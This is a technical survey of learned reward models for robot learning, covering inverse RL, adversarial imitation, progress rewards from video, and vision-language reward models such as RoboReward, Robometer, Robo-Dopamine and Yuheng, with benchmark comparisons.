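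"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The method learned a reward based on 22 features of the roads and turns, then used it to predict routes for 7,403 trips it had not seen. The predicted routes shared an average of 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 72.4% when assuming that drivers take the fastest route.

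The formula misleads when chance plays a part. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can take a safe route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise costs 100. The model treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose for a fee of log 2 = 0.69, so it may predict the shortcut. The later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness in its own choices only:

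expected sum of γᵗ × (reward at step t + entropy of the action choice at step t)

Lucky outcomes then get no bonus. The reward is still trained to make the demonstrations likely, and it can be a neural network that takes images as input.

All of this depends on the assumed link between what people want and what they do. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that most IRL algorithms assume some form of noisy optimality, while real people avoid risks and discount the future in ways these models leave out. They cite experiments in which a wrong model of the demonstrator led to large errors in the inferred reward. Such errors may not matter if the aim is only to reproduce the behaviour, because a reward that misrepresents the person's motives can still produce it.

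### A classifier as the reward

Half of the training rule is expensive, because finding out what an agent with the current reward would do means training one, and then training it again after every small change to the reward. Adversarial imitation improves the reward and the policy side by side instead. Its best-known form is GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which Ho and Ermon published in 2016. A classifier D looks at a state s and an action a and outputs the probability that they came from the expert and not from the agent. Training adjusts D to maximise

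average of log D(s, a) over expert data + average of log(1 − D(s, a)) over agent data

and the agent learns to make the same quantity small, which means passing for the expert. Its reward can be −log(1 − D). A step that the classifier gives a 10% chance of being the expert's earns 0.11, and one that it gives a 90% chance earns 2.30. As the agent improves, the classifier has to find subtler differences.

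GAIL requires the expert's actions, which a video doesn't contain. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) removed this requirement by giving the classifier two successive states, D(s, s′), instead of a state and an action. They argue that an imitator should have the same effect on the world as the expert but needn't take the same actions. In simulation, the method did about as well as methods that use the expert's actions.

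The classifier takes a change between frames as input because a single frame is often ambiguous. A photograph of a hand on a table doesn't show which way the hand is wiping. *Imitation Learning from Video by Leveraging Proprioception* (2019) therefore gives the classifier four consecutive frames. The policy takes the robot's own joint measurements as input, not the video.

Images add a problem because the classifier can use any difference between the two sets of recordings. If the expert videos were recorded on a sunny morning and the robot practises in the evening, the classifier can tell them apart by brightness alone. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) explains why this gets worse during training. At first the agent is clumsy, so the classifier can distinguish it from the expert by how it performs the task. As the agent learns to handle objects much as the expert does,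 the classifier relies increasingly on irrelevant differences. The agent then loses reward because of the lighting, which it can't control, and its performance suffers in the experiments. The paper's remedy is to constrain the classifier to task-relevant patterns. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) adds a training penalty meant to favour features that stay informative when the setting changes. According to the paper, without some such remedy the policy may settle in states that don't correspond to any meaningful behaviour.

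A good result can also be misleading. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so if an attempt ends when the robot falls over, the agent earns more reward by staying upright, whatever the classifier has learned. Gleave and Toyer mention a simulated hopping robot that learned seemingly competent movement from a fixed positive reward at every step. They recommend comparing algorithms on attempts of fixed length, which prevents this.

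### Time as a label: Rank2Reward

A classifier of this kind gives little guidance to an agent early in training. If everything the agent does looks unlike the expert, every attempt earns a low reward, and the agent can't tell which attempts came closer to succeeding. The order of the frames can provide this information. Later frames in a successful video are usually closer to the goal, so a frame's timestamp serves as a progress label without human annotation.

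*Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) combined the two ideas. Its method starts from videos of one task, without recorded actions.

1. Pick two frames at random from the same video. The later one counts as preferred.
2. Train a network to give each frame a score u, using the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section. No person compares anything, because the timestamps supply the answers.
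3. Turn the score into a probability of progress, p = 1 / (1 + e^−u). With the starting frame's score set to 0, this is the model's probability that a frame comes later than the start. A score of 2 gives p = 0.88 and a score of 4 gives 0.98.
4. Let the robot practise, and train a classifier D to tell the expert's frames from the robot's.
5. Reward the robot for each frame with log p + α × (log D − log(1 − D)), where α sets the weight of the classifier.
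6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 while the policy improves. The ranking network stays fixed.

The method includes the classifier because the ranking network was trained only on successful videos, so its scores for other frames are arbitrary. Yang and colleagues show this in a two-dimensional maze, where the network gave high scores to regions that the demonstrator never entered. The ratio D / (1 − D) estimates how often the expert visits a state compared with the agent. With α = 1, a frame from late in the task with p = 0.95 and D = 0.5 gets a reward of −0.05. A frame unlike the demonstrations, with p = 0.99 but D = 0.05, gets −2.95. This is a form of pessimism, because it penalizes the agent for leaving the states that the demonstrations cover.

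The simulated tests used eight tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark for robot arms, with three training runs each. Rank2Reward did clearly better than all the other methods at hammering, drawer opening, button pressing and assembly. It roughly tied with the best of them at reaching and door closing, and did worse than ROT, which matches whole trajectories, at pushing and door opening. AIRL, another comparison method, uses only the classifier term of Rank2Reward's reward, so the difference between their results is a fair measure of what frame order adds. That difference is large on the four tasks where Rank2Reward did best and small on reaching, pushing and door opening.

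On a real robot arm, Yang and colleagues compared Rank2Reward only with GAIL, on six tasks. Both methods learned to reach and to push, though GAIL's pushes ended 1.26 cm off target. Rank2Reward also learned to push around an obstacle, open a drawer and draw, which GAIL did not. When sweeping objects off a table, Rank2Reward cleared them all, while GAIL left 60% of them. Even the harder tasks took less than two hours of practice.

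The reward model covers a single task, and its classifier is sensitive to changes in the background, so the lighting problem remains. Yang and colleagues also trained a version on 20,000 clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos, using the last frame of each clip as the goal. They tested this version on four randomly chosen clips but didn't use it to train a robot. The reward generally rose as a clip approached its true goal, but not when the goal came from another clip.

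### Videos of people

Footage of people is far more plentiful than footage of robots, but a human hand looks and moves differently from a gripper, and the footage is rarely filmed from the robot's camera position. Even if the hand's position in every frame were known, the robot might have no matching pose.

In *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022) learned a distance between two images instead of matching poses. The distance is roughly how long a competent person would take to get from one scene to the other. They trained on 220,847 short clips, mostly filmed with handheld devices, of people doing things such as moving a book or putting a brush under a magazine, and didn't use the descriptions that come with the clips. The user sets the robot a task by supplying a picture of the finished result from the robot's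 own camera.

They tried two ways of learning the distance. The first trains a network with squared error to predict the number of time steps between any two frames from a clip. The second maps each frame to a point in an abstract space, pulling together frames within 0.2 seconds of each other and pushing apart frames separated by more than 0.4 seconds. The distance between two points is then used as the distance between the scenes. That distance is the same in both directions, so only the first method can represent that knocking a cup over is quicker than standing it up again.

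The distance might carry over from people to a robot because only the order of the scenes has to stay the same. If a robot is half as fast as a person, all distances double, but the scene closest to the goal is still the closest. Objects also obey the same physics whoever moves them. And since the clips vary so much in people, rooms and camera angles, the network may treat a robot arm as one more variation.

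The robot's reward at each step was minus the predicted distance to the goal, scaled down so that it would not outweigh a bonus of 1 for success. In simulation, the robot needed ten times as many samples with the success bonus alone as with the second version to reach the same performance at pushing a puck, and more than eighteen times as many at opening a drawer. For the drawer, however, the researchers had to add a picture of the halfway point, with the gripper in the handle, so part of the gain may come from it. Three easier tasks left little room for improvement.

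The learned distance was much less reliable without the success bonus. The robot learned to close a drawer from it, but in the pushing task it quickly learned to match the arm's position in the goal picture and ignored the puck. The arm's position is the easiest way to tell how much time has passed, since the arm moves all the time and the puck only briefly. Good scores on human video also didn't predict how well a reward would work for the robot. The regression network that ordered unseen human clips better was the worse reward.

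Both methods belong to an earlier stage of the field. Rank2Reward needs a new model for each task, and the distance functions need a new goal image. The newer systems that Zhang and colleagues survey usually take a written instruction instead, and they train on a mix of human and robot video with several kinds of label. Frame order is still one of those labels because it requires no annotation. Many developers now also add artificial failures, for instance by playing successful videos backwards.

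### When time and progress come apart

Treating elapsed time as progress assumes that the task advances throughout the video. Alakuijala and colleagues found that demonstrators often sat idle after finishing, even in clips of about four seconds. As a result, their model predicted a nonzero distance between the goal image and itself, which they had to subtract. On unseen clips, the regression models' predictions of the time between two frames were off by about 1.5 seconds on average.

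The harm from a pause in a demonstration depends on the loss. Regression on elapsed time trains the network to raise the score even while nothing happens. A ranking loss does less harm, because two identical frames must get the same score whatever their timestamps. But the network can still reduce that loss by finding something that distinguishes the frames, such as a moving shadow.

Elapsed time is a less reliable measure of progress when the robot retries a step or undoes its work. In a 75-second video, for example, the robot might grip a towel at 20 seconds, drop it at 25, grip it again at 45 and finish at 75. Labeling each moment by the fraction of time elapsed gives the first grip 0.27 and the drop 0.33, so dropping the towel counts as progress. The two grips look the same but get different labels, 0.27 and 0.60.

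Other demonstrations can partly correct this. Suppose there are nine more videos without a drop, in which the robot grips the towel at 20 seconds and finishes at 50. A network that sees one frame at a time can only learn the average label for each picture, which is 0.41 for a grip and 0.33 for the drop, so the grip now correctly scores higher. This correction depends on drops being rare and on the network being unable to tell the videos apart, but a network that takes earlier frames as input can tell them apart. Successful videos also leave out every drop from which the robot never recovered, so even the average label for a dropped towel is too high.

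Averaging can't help with repeated steps, which look alike but should get different scores. Zhang and colleagues argue that a progress model needs a memory of which subgoals are complete, which are pending and which the robot has undone. They also point out that tests on smooth, successful demonstrations can't expose these faults, because a model that tracked only elapsed time would get full marks on such videos.

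The results for SARM and Event2Reward in the previous section are consistent with this. Elapsed time is a reasonable label for a short task that a skilled person does in one go, but a poor one for the long, messy tasks where robots most need a progress reward.

### Recognising failures that the model has never seen

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) learns only from successful demonstrations. Its model scores the last half-second of movement by comparing it with what a successful robot would have done from the same starting point, rather than scoring how close to completion a single frame looks. Single frames can be misleading because a robot that has just dropped an object right next to its target can look close to success.

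A pretrained image network with fixed weights turns each frame into a long list of numbers. A second network learns to predict the numbers for a later frame of a successful video from the written instruction and four earlier frames, taken a quarter of a second apart. It trains on human and robot demonstrations from two large public collections. During scoring, it predicts the numbers for the frame half a second ahead. Subtracting the starting frame's numbers from this prediction gives the expected change, and subtracting them from the recorded frame's numbers gives the real change.

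The reward depends on two comparisons. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Let m be the size of the smaller change divided by the size of the larger one. Then

reward = c × m − 0.3 × (1 − m)

with the result kept between −1 and 1. A perfect match earns 1 and a movement in exactly the opposite direction earns −1. If the robot is stuck and almost nothing changes, m is close to 0 and the reward is about −0.3. An object that flies out of the gripper produces too large a change, which also makes m small.

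So the model doesn't learn what failure looks like. It treats every departure from the expected movement as bad, so it can respond to a stall or a spill that no training video contained, but it also penalizes harmless departures. For example, a robot that makes the right movement at twice the expected speed has m = 0.5 and scores only 0.35. The model makes a single prediction for each situation, so if a towel can be folded from the left or the right, one of the two may score badly. When the right thing to do is wait, the predicted and actual changes are both close to zero, and their directions mean little. The proof that small prediction errors have small effects does not cover this case.

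The first experiment tested whether Dream2Reward's rewards separate good attempts from bad ones, using 400 recordings of a real robot on four tasks. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher average reward than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Dream2Reward scored 0.95, Robometer 0.93 and Robo-Dopamine 0.41. Without the written instruction, Dream2Reward's score fell to 0.80. The test is easier than it sounds, because 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations and all 166 failures came from a trained policy. A model could therefore score well just by distinguishing a person's control of the robot from the policy's.

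Training a policy is a stricter test of a reward model. Researchers trained a simulated robot from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave door, using the model's output as the only reward, with five runs per task. By the end of training, the robot succeeded almost every time with Dream2Reward but learned neither task with Robo-Dopamine. For the microwave task, the researchers also checked the 20% of evaluations that each model rewarded most highly. The robot had closed the door in all of these under Dream2Reward and in 0.5% of them under Robo-Dopamine. They did not run Robometer in this comparison.

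On the real robot, they scored 50 demonstrations and 50 of the policy's own attempts for each of four tasks, including opening a bag to put a package in. They then used the scores to improve the policy offline. The improved policy succeeded in 69 of 200 trials, compared with 34 for plain imitation, 45 with Robo-Dopamine's scores and 56 with Robometer's. The gain over imitation is too large to be explained by chance. The lead over Robometer could be due to chance, although it appeared on all four tasks.

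## How do reward models that cover many tasks and robots work?

Most of the reward models described so far cover a single task. A general reward model takes a video and a written instruction, and scores how well the robot in the video carries out the instruction. A recording of a robot folding a towel should get a high score for "fold the towel in half" and a low one for "put the towel in the basket". If the model has learned well enough how words relate to scenes, it can score tasks and robots that its training videos didn't contain.

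Robot recordings alone provide little of this knowledge, so developers start from a VLM, which has already learned about objects and language from a very large collection of images and text. To measure how much this helps, *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) compared its VLM-based model with a smaller network trained on the same million recordings, which used ready-made image and sentence features but no VLM. Both ranked failed, partial and successful attempts by robots in unfamiliar settings. The smaller network did no better than chance, while the VLM-based model put most pairs in the right order. The VLM was also about eight times as large, so size may account for part of the gap.

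### Using a VLM without training it

The quickest method is to ask an existing VLM for a score. Lee and colleagues gave 20 models a task description and a video and asked each for a whole-number score from 1 to 5. Some of the mistakes would be obvious to any person. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a 2025 model that Google DeepMind trained on robot data, gave 5 out of 5 to a failed attempt to open a drawer, in which the gripper came down beside the handle and the drawer stayed shut. It gave 2 to an attempt that did open the drawer. When the researchers asked for a description of the failed attempt, the model correctly listed the box, the handle and the cans in the background, but then described fingers closing around the handle and pulling, which is what usually happens in such a task but not what happened in the video.

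Another weakness of scoring every frame of a video in order is that a VLM can output steadily rising numbers without using the pictures. GVL (Generative Value Learning) removes this shortcut by shuffling the frames before asking the VLM for each frame's progress percentage. If the VLM receives frames 3, 1, 4 and 2 and answers 60, 0, 100 and 30, GVL puts the answers back in the original frame order, which gives 0, 30, 60 and 100.

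TOPReward (2026) computes rewards from the probability that a VLM answers "true" when asked whether a video completes the task, rather than asking the VLM for a number. A VLM writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to "true". If that probability rises from 2% to 50% during an attempt, the reward rises from −3.9 to −0.7, even though the VLM might never have answered "true". The method then rescales the rewards within each video to lie between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues had to skip this step when comparing different attempts, because most videos end near 1 after rescaling.

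Zhang and colleagues ran GVL with GPT-5 mini and TOPReward with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba. On successful recordings from unfamiliar settings, the correlation between score and elapsed time was 0.21 for GVL and 0.40 for TOPReward, compared with 0.94 for their own trained model. They conclude that scores from untrained models reflect how well a scene fits a description and are not calibrated measures of progress. But these tests used VLMs from 2025, and a much stronger VLM did far better in a later comparison, in which it also received pictures of the task at known stages.

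### RoboReward: one grade per attempt

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues released RoboReward, a pair of VLMs trained to grade the end of an attempt on the five-level scale described earlier. The training data came from two collections of real robot recordings. Open X-Embodiment contains about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. Many of the demonstrations are nearly identical, so the team took at most 1,200 from each component dataset and gave them all a 5. RoboArena contains trials of robot policies, including many failures, that people had scored from 0 to 100, and the team converted these scores to the five levels. Since the demonstrations contain almost no failures, the team made artificial ones by pairing videos with the wrong instruction or cutting them short.

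This gave 45,072 training examples, of which 7,337 came from RoboArena. The researchers fine-tuned the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, leaving the part that processes images unchanged. Another 2,831 examples, with task descriptions that don't occur in the training set, make up the benchmark RoboRewardBench. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted grade and the correct one.

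| Model | Released | Mean error in grades |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | January 2026 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.81 |
| RoboReward 4B | January 2026 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 2025 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, not fine-tuned | 2025 | 0.89 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 2025 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, not fine-tuned | 2025 | 1.03 |
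| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 2025 | 1.61 |

If all five grades were equally common, answering 3 every time would give an average error of 1.2 grades, and answering at random would give 1.6. The weakest model in the table is therefore about as accurate as random guessing, and the best is still off by two-thirds of a grade on average.

The benchmark probably overstates GPT-5 mini's accuracy, because the model checked the labels first and the annotators who then confirmed or discarded each label could see its reasoning. On the RoboArena part of the benchmark, where people gave the original scores, GPT-5 mini's error is 0.86, compared with 0.77 for RoboReward 8B and 0.81 for RoboReward 4B.

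Fine-tuning reduced error on average but not everywhere. On the benchmark's 71 examples from one source, which show a two-armed robot reaching for a towel or unfolding it, fine-tuning raised the 8B model's error from 1.09 to 1.39 and the 4B model's from 1.00 to 1.28. The training set contains only 161 examples from this source. On a set of pick-and-place tasks with 2,384 training examples, the 8B model's error fell from 0.54 to 0.10. A general reward model's average error is thus a poor guide to its error on a particular task.

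### Robometer: a score for every frame

RoboReward gives one grade for the end of a video, so a user who wants rewards during an attempt has to run it repeatedly on the video so far. Robometer, which Liang and colleagues published in March 2026, outputs a progress score and a probability of success for each frame. It can also predict which of two videos is better.

Its training set, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 entries and covers 21 types of robot as well as people. About 80% are demonstrations by skilled operators. Another 13% come from collections that mix successes with failures, mostly simulated ones, and the rest include footage of people in kitchens and of tasks that both a person and a robot performed. Each entry pairs a video with an instruction, so the total slightly overstates the number of separate recordings. For one dataset, the team added each subtask, such as "pick orange", as its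 own entry, which turned 34,098 long recordings into 216,911 entries.

The operators often kept recording after finishing the task. For each source, a researcher watched ten recordings, marked when the task was complete and set one cut-off for the whole source, for instance at 95% of each recording's length. This took about two minutes per source. If the endings varied too much for this, the team used the recordings only for comparisons between videos.

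The network is the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with a few additions. During training, its input is a single sequence:

1. the written instruction;
2. eight frames of the first video, each followed by an extra "progress token";
3. a separator;
4. eight frames of the second video;
5. a "preference token".

These tokens are positions in the sequence where the network collects information, which small added networks turn into predictions. The VLM processes the sequence in one direction, so each position can use only what comes before it. The progress token after frame 3 therefore depends only on the instruction and the first three frames, so the score can be computed while the robot is still moving. The preference token comes last so that it can use both videos. All videos have eight frames, so the network can't learn to prefer the shorter one.

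Training minimises the sum of three losses:

loss = L(progress) + L(preference) + L(success)

**Progress.** The target for a frame in a demonstration is the fraction of the time to completion that has passed. The network doesn't predict this number directly. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and assigns each bin a probability. The target becomes a set of probabilities too, split between the two nearest bins. If the bin centres are 0.05, 0.15 and so on, a target of 0.38 puts 0.7 on the bin at 0.35 and 0.3 on the bin at 0.45, because 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.38. With q for the target probabilities, p for the predicted ones and T for the number of frames, the loss is the cross-entropy

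L(progress) = −(1/T) × Σ over frames t, Σ over bins i of q(t, i) × log p(t, i)

At run time, the score is the average of the bin centres, weighted by their predicted probabilities p. Bins suit ambiguous frames because the network can split its probability between two possible stages, with half near 0.3 and half near 0.8. However, the score is still the average, 0.55, which may be wrong for both stages.

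**Preference.** From the preference token, the network computes a number m, which is large if the first video is better. With σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m), the loss is

L(preference) = −log σ(m) if the first video is better, −log(1 − σ(m)) if the second is better

The pairs were made without anyone comparing videos by hand. Each pair consists of a success and a failure at the same task, a video that matches the instruction and one that shows a different task, or a demonstration and the same demonstration partly played backwards. Comparing the videos in each pair lets the network learn from failed recordings, which have no progress targets.

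The formula resembles the Bradley-Terry rule, but m is computed from both videos together rather than as the difference between two rewards. The robot never receives m as a reward. The comparisons improve the reward only indirectly, by changing the large network that also produces the progress scores. When Liang and colleagues tried the Bradley-Terry version, it ranked attempts much worse. They attribute the difference to the VLM's ability to relate parts of its input to each other, which it can use to compare the videos only if both are in the same sequence.

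**Success.** The target s is 1 for frames in which the task is complete and 0 for earlier ones, and ŝ is the predicted probability of success:

L(success) = −average over frames of [a × s × log ŝ + b × (1 − s) × log(1 − ŝ)]

Most frames show an unfinished task, so a network could get a low loss by always predicting failure. The weights a and b prevent this by making the finished frames count as much, in total, as the unfinished ones. The loss skips frames just before completion, where even a person might not be sure whether the task is done. In use, a success probability above 0.6 ends the attempt, so no one has to watch the robot and press a button.

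To find out what each loss contributes, the researchers trained versions without some of them. They measured how well each version ranked attempts, on a scale where 1 means every pair is in the right order and 0 means chance. In unfamiliar settings, the version with only the progress and success losses scored about 0.3. Adding the preference loss raised this to a little over 0.5, and then adding the failed recordings raised it to 0.64. Leaving out only the success loss lowered it to 0.60. The progress loss gives the reward its scale from 0 to 1, but most of the ability to tell good attempts from bad comes from the comparisons.

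Robometer's performance depends on both its method and the amount of training data. When trained on RoboReward's much smaller training set, Robometer scored 0.55 on the ranking test, versus 0.50 for RoboReward 4B and 0.47 for RoboReward 8B. That version had an error of 0.75 on RoboRewardBench, better than RoboReward 4B but worse than RoboReward 8B. The full training run took about two days on four GPUs.

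### Three separate models

Robometer trains one network with three losses, whereas Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained three separate copies of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The first copy compares the current frame with an earlier one and outputs +1 if the current frame is closer to the goal and −1 if it is further away. The second gives a progress score in steps of 0.1, and the third outputs 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it isn't. All three answer in ordinary text, and a program extracts the number.

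The training data come from 24 sources, including robots, people and simulations. From each recording, the team took eleven evenly spaced frames and labelled them 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0, so these labels measure only elapsed time. The progress and completion models learned to output the right answer. The comparison model learned by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Let g be the change in the log probability of the better answer since training began, and b the same for the worse answer. The loss is

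−log σ(β × (g − b))

where β is a constant. Minimising it makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one than it was in the original VLM.

The gains over the original VLM were modest. The comparison model's rank correlation with the true order of frames rose from 0.26 to 0.30. The progress model's mean error fell from 0.38 to 0.30, and the share of its labels that were exactly right rose from 13.1% to 13.9%. If the test frames are spread evenly over the eleven labels, as the training frames are, always answering 0.5 would give a mean error of 0.27, lower than the model's. Some of the error must come from the labels, since elapsed time is often a poor measure of progress, but these results suggest that the model's scores for single frames carry little information.

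Wu and colleagues nevertheless found that training on these rewards improved policies, and that the progress model helped most. A reward that is wrong about most frames can still be useful if its errors cancel out over many attempts.

### Robo-Dopamine: how much changed between two moments

Judging change can be easier than judging a single picture. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM to estimate how far the task has moved between "before" and "after" moments. The model also receives a task description and pictures of the start and the goal.

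To create the training labels, people mark the key moments that divide a demonstration into subtasks. A program then picks the same number of points from each subtask, however long it lasted, and numbers all the points from 0 to M. Point i has progress Φ = i/M. Each subtask therefore accounts for an equal share of the progress, whereas in SARM a subtask's share depends on its average duration.

The simplest quantity to predict would be the difference in progress between the two moments. But small errors add up over a long attempt, and the total could pass 1 or fall below 0. The model therefore predicts a relative change, called a hop. If progress goes from Φ₁ to Φ₂, then

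hop = (Φ₂ − Φ₁) / (1 − Φ₁) for a step forward

hop = (Φ₂ − Φ₁) / Φ₁ for a step back

A hop measures a step forward as a share of the distance still to go, and a step back as a share of the distance already covered. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 is a hop of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, and going from 0.6 to 0.3 is a hop of −0.3 / 0.6 = −0.5. Since no hop can cover more than the remaining distance or undo more than the distance covered, the running total always stays between 0 and 1.

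It can still drift within that range, so the system averages three estimates to get the final score. The first adds up the hops from moment to moment, which makes it sensitive to small movements. The other two each use a single hop, one from the start to the present and one back from the goal, so they don't accumulate errors.

The direct estimates from the start and from the goal also serve as a check. Tan and colleagues observed that the two tend to agree in familiar situations and to diverge in unfamiliar ones, where a policy might otherwise collect reward that it hasn't earned. In an optional version of the system, d is the difference between these estimates divided by their average, and the weight given to the new information is

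w = e^(−αd²)

where α sets how strict the check is. With α = 1, estimates of 0.58 and 0.66 give w = 0.98, so the score moves almost freely. Estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 give w = 0.24, and the score mostly stays where it was. This is a sensible precaution, but both estimates come from the same network, and the check can't catch an error that affects them equally.

The training set contains 35 million pairs of moments from about 3,400 hours of video, covering more than 350 everyday tasks. Several cameras film each moment, and one on the robot's wrist can show what the arm blocks from the others' view. The user supplies one demonstration to adapt the model to a new task, so it is less general than a model that needs only an instruction.

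### Yuheng: a demonstration as a ruler

An instruction such as "close the drawer" describes the end of the task but not how much progress each step represents. Reaching the handle could reasonably count as 20% or as 60%, so a model that has only the instruction may score the same step differently for two robots. *Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by giving the model a few pictures from one successful demonstration, each with a progress value that the user chooses. The model then scores the current frame on this scale.

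Suppose there are K reference pictures with progress values p₁ to p_K. The network gives each one a probability π, according to how well the current frame matches that stage, and the score is

progress = Σ πᵢ × pᵢ

Training splits the target probability between the two reference pictures on either side of a frame's true progress. With reference pictures at 0%, 25%, 70% and 100%, a frame at 40% true progress has a target of 2/3 on the 25% picture and 1/3 on the 70% picture. The loss is again cross-entropy.

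The model follows the scale it receives. In a drawer-closing example, the researchers changed only the middle picture's value, from 20% to 60%, and the score for that moment rose from 20.3% to 59.9%. The demonstration can also come from a different body. Given four pictures of a human hand putting a cucumber in a crate, the model scored the end of a robot gripper's successful attempt at 97.6%. In a failed attempt by a five-fingered robot hand, the score reached 42.3% and fell to 1.1% after the hand dropped the cucumber.

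Yuheng also labels progress without using elapsed time. Large general models first wrote a description of each task's stages, then used it to score every frame, including frames from failed attempts. The scores could stay the same or fall during a recording. The training set had 16,321 recordings, about 1/65 as many as Robometer's.

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,101 recordings of 90 unfamiliar tasks, in which 60% of the attempts failed or only partly succeeded. Their comparison, from November 2026, is much more recent than RoboRewardBench and includes OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, a general model not specially trained for the task. In the table, the outcome column shows how often the final score fell in the right third of the scale. The agreement column averages that figure with two others, which show how often a model correctly ordered pairs of frames from the same attempt and pairs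 from different attempts.

| Model | Pictures besides the attempt | Agreement | Outcome | Mean error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuheng 27B | Reference pictures | 75.7% | 78.7% | 9.8 |
| GPT-6-Astra | Reference pictures | 75.5% | 80.9% | 12.0 |
| Yuheng 4B | Reference pictures | 73.3% | 74.1% | 11.3 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 8B | Start and end | 64.9% | 73.1% | 21.9 |
| Robometer 4B | None | 63.5% | 54.6% | 22.9 |
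| RoboReward 8B | None | 61.3% | 57.3% | 18.5 |

Half of the attempts ended in the lowest third, so a program that called every attempt a failure would get 50% in the outcome column. Robometer and RoboReward do only slightly better. In an example that shows why, a robot lifts a fork and drops it outside the intended box, so true progress falls from 70% to 0. Yuheng's score falls from 68% to 3%, but Robometer's rises to 71%.

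The comparison favours Yuheng in two ways. The models at the bottom of the table had no reference pictures, because they can't use them, and the benchmark's labels came from the same procedure as Yuheng's training labels, although people reviewed and corrected them. GPT-6-Astra's result is more striking because it didn't have the second advantage. Given a few labelled pictures, a strong general model now matches the best specialised one, but it reasons at length before each answer.

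The researchers also trained Yuheng with elapsed time as the label, using only successful recordings. The 4B version then reached 62.7% agreement, slightly below Robometer, and the 27B version reached only 58.5%, so reference pictures alone don't explain Yuheng's lead. Most of the lead seems to come from using labels that follow the state of the task and from including failures.

### Where the models are weak

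A camera doesn't measure force. A plug jammed against the edge of a socket can look like one going in, and a weak grip looks like a firm one until the object slips. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer may miss such failures until they become visible. Cloth is also difficult. They tested failure detection on seven tasks, using a score that combines the share of failures a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Robometer averaged 0.81 but scored 0.58 on towel folding, its worst task. A simple method based on how uncertain the robot's policy was also scored 0.58 on that task, and RoboReward 4B scored 0.40. With only about fourteen recordings per task, these figures are rough.

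Most of these models use one camera, and the robot's own arm often blocks the view at the moment of contact. Robo-Dopamine uses extra cameras, which helps if the robot has them.

Robometer uses only eight frames of video, always including the first and the current one. Four minutes into a task, the frames are about 34 seconds apart, so it can miss the robot dropping something and picking it up again. Yuheng scores each frame separately, so it can't count repeated steps that look alike. Robometer's score also depends on how the instruction is worded. In a multi-step coffee-making task, the score stalled or fell with a short instruction but rose steadily when the instruction spelled out the steps.

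A reward model scoring a finished recording can choose frames from the whole video, but one scoring a robot in the middle of a task has only the video so far. When Liu and colleagues limited Robometer to the video so far, its agreement fell from 63.5% to 59.5% and its mean error rose from 22.9 to 29.3 points, possibly in part because the model has learned to associate the end of a clip with the end of a task. It also did badly on recordings of successful attempts that the researchers cut off halfway.

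A large VLM takes longer to produce a score than a robot takes to make its next movement. Wu and colleagues therefore query the model only every few steps and repeat the last reward in between, so a robot that drops a cup just after a query keeps earning the old reward until the next one. Liang and colleagues let the robot carry on and add the rewards afterwards, before the policy trains on the recording. The policy can still learn from these rewards, but they come too late to stop a robot that is about to spill something.

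## How does reinforcement learning use a learned reward?

A reward model only outputs numbers. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses them to improve a policy by identifying which actions led to high numbers and making those actions more likely. It can do this while the robot practises, or afterwards on stored recordings.

### The online loop

Liang and colleagues used Robometer to train a physical robot arm to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on the table. The arm started with π₀, a large pretrained policy from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, which completed the task in 20% of trials.

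1. The policy acts. It receives camera images and the arm's joint positions, and the arm carries out eight actions at a time.
2. The reward model scores the video. Robometer gives each step a progress score and a probability of success.
3. If the probability of success passes 0.6, the attempt counts as a success and ends. Otherwise it ends after 240 steps.
4. A person puts the bowl back in the rack.
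5. The algorithm updates the policy using the attempts so far, and the loop starts again.

The whole run took 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes.

To update the policy, the algorithm learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the return after taking action a in state s. It repeatedly moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. If only the last step of an attempt earns a reward, the estimate for the last action rises first, then the one for the action before it, and so on back to the grasp that made success possible. The policy then shifts towards actions with high Q values.

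π₀ produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it in several steps. Liang and colleagues left π₀ unchanged and used an algorithm called DSRL to train a small network that chooses the starting noise, so practice mostly selects among movements that π₀ can already make. This makes learning fast, but it would help little if π₀ could not do the task at all.

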